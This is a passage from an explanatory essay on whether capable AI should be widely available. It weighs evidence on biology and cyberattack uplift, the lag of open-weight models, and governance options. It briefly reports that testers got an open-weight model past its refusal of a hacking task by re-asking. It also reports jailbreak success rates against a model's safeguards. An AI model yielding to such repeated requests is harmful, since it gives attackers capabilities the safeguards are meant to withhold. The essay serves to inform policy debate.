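So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

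The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer, or about the stronger models of late 2026. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Results from written tests are more worrying. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that leading models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of biology and chemistry, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Anthropic has set its own two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, the lower for known kinds of weapon and the higher for new kinds. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November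 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

### What AI adds in cyberattacks

Hacking needs no laboratory, and the evidence that AI can do it is much stronger. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

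The test made the attack easier than it would usually be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another test, on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

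Criminals are already using AI. In September 2026, companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, but cyberattacks had not yet risen to match (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, none of which exploited new weaknesses. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

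AI helps defenders too. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Every user can install a fix within minutes, although many don't. Protecting billions of people from a new disease takes much longer. Wide access to AI is therefore easier to justify for hacking, where most damage is repairable, than for biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

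### How soon anyone can download it

Open-weight models appeal to users because they can run them independently of any company, but this also means that no company can cut off a criminal who has downloaded one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk irreversible. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

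The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score for general ability that a closed model had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. In hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available to download between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

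Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent. Much of the model's hacking skill probably comes from being good at programming, which is one of the main reasons people want it.

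Open models also do a lot of good. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants using a model that runs on their phones without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Mozilla says the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An American ban would not have removed Chinese models such as Kimi.

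### Would a single holder be safer?

If capable AI is too dangerous for everyone to have, it might seem safest to let only one government or company have it. 80,000 Hours lists three advantages of this approach. A single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. Great powers could not go to war with each other if one country held all the power. Terrorists would also find it much harder to get dangerous AI.

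The disadvantage is that nobody could correct the holder. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended after Vietnam invaded. No outside country could invade a government that ruled the world. AI could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. Even a kind ruler might make mistaken values permanent, as the Romans might have done with slavery if they had held such power.

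The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to such a ruler, because people who seize power are not a random sample. 80,000 Hours thinks they would quite likely have other bad traits. If a single holder had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyrant, and that would be as bad as a catastrophic attack, the danger would be about the same as with a billion holders and defences that stopped 99.99 per cent of attacks. Dispersal would be much safer if the defences stopped 99.999 per cent, with a risk of about 1 per cent, but a single holder would be much safer if they stopped only 99 per cent.

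Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison shows why people who agree about human nature can still disagree about giving everyone capable AI. People who expect good defences will worry more about a tyrant, while those who expect cheap weapons and no defence against them will worry more about misuse by individuals.

Some people are less worried about a tyrant, for reasons that 80,000 Hours considers plausible but not very convincing. One is that AI might make goods so cheap that even a slightly generous ruler could give everyone a comfortable life, though many rich people could already help the poorest at little cost to themselves and don't. Another is that a ruler who can't lose power has less reason to silence critics. 80,000 Hours also warns that the race to become that ruler could make powerful people take reckless risks.

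Others argue that some concentration of power is unavoidable, because preventing the spread of dangerous AI requires enough power to stop people from building it. On this view, the alternatives all have gaps. Defences would have to work against every weapon AI could design. Threats of retaliation may restrain nine nuclear states but not thousands of small groups. Controls on materials fail if the materials are common.

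Bostrom's remedies are stronger global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone preparing an attack. In one illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Bostrom acknowledges serious downsides but hardly discusses them. They are central to this question because a government could also use this surveillance to find all its opponents.

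### Stopping before anyone has it

Another proposal is to ban superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. This would avoid both dangers for a while, since neither a tyrant nor a terrorist could use superintelligence before it was built.

One objection is that a small group might not need superintelligence to take power, so a ban would have to cover weaker systems and start soon to prevent this. Existing open models would still be in circulation. Somebody would also have to inspect data centres around the world, which would become harder as training got cheaper.

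The inspectors would have considerable power, but less than the owner of a superintelligence, because they could stop others from building one without having one themselves. The temptation to abuse power would be greatest when the ban was about to end, because whoever decided to lift it might also decide who built the first system.

### Wide access with a few abilities withheld

Most people never need help with a cyberattack or a dangerous virus, so a company can offer everyone a capable model that refuses such requests. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that used tricks to get around its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts worked. Monitoring helps because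 the company can block someone who keeps trying.

The company that develops a model decides what to withhold and from whom. OpenAI defined its own "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached this level and released it with safeguards. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. If it misjudges a security researcher, that person could lose help with legitimate work, while OpenAI can still use the unrestricted model. Published criteria and an independent appeal would reduce this power without giving everyone these hacking abilities.

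Governments could instead leave AI unrestricted and control a physical step that an attacker can't avoid. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own DNA synthesis machines themselves. An official who can refuse an order for DNA has far less power than one who can decide what everybody's AI will discuss. But this approach works only against attacks that require such a step, and cyberattacks generally don't.

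### Defenders first

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could secure their software first. In June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

A head start helps more when defenders work faster. If they fix 1 per cent of the remaining flaws every day, 55 per cent of the flaws are left after two months, 30 per cent after four months and 12 per cent after seven. The four to seven months before open models catch up could therefore make a large difference, but only to organisations that install the fixes.

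Anthropic chose which organisations got the head start. A small hospital or foreign government it left out had to wait, and those it chose could in principle have used the model to attack others. A public body could choose the defenders instead, but it might favour its own country's companies or spies. Publishing the list of chosen organisations and setting an end date in advance would make favouritism easier to see and limit how long it lasts.

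A few months would achieve less in biology, because vaccines and better ventilation take longer to reach people than a software update does. Like Buterin, Bostrom wants to speed up protective technologies, but he would also slow dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first.

### Several trusted holders

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely whenever this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted actors, such as Congress and auditors. The risk of misuse depends heavily on whether each holder can act alone. Suppose five holders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to misuse a dangerous ability. If each has a separate copy, the chance that at least one misuses it is 23 per cent. If the ability works only when three of the five agree, the chance of misuse falls to about 0.1 per cent.

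The second figure assumes the holders are independent. If one party controls three of the five, it has the same power as a single holder. Requiring agreement also slows the response to an emergency, and a minority could block a use that would save lives.

A few secure data centres could run the most dangerous AI systems, while a legislature, or citizens voting directly, decided what those systems should do. People would then have a say over the systems without being able to misuse them. But they would depend on whoever guarded the data centres to carry out their decisions, and would need a way to replace guards who refused.
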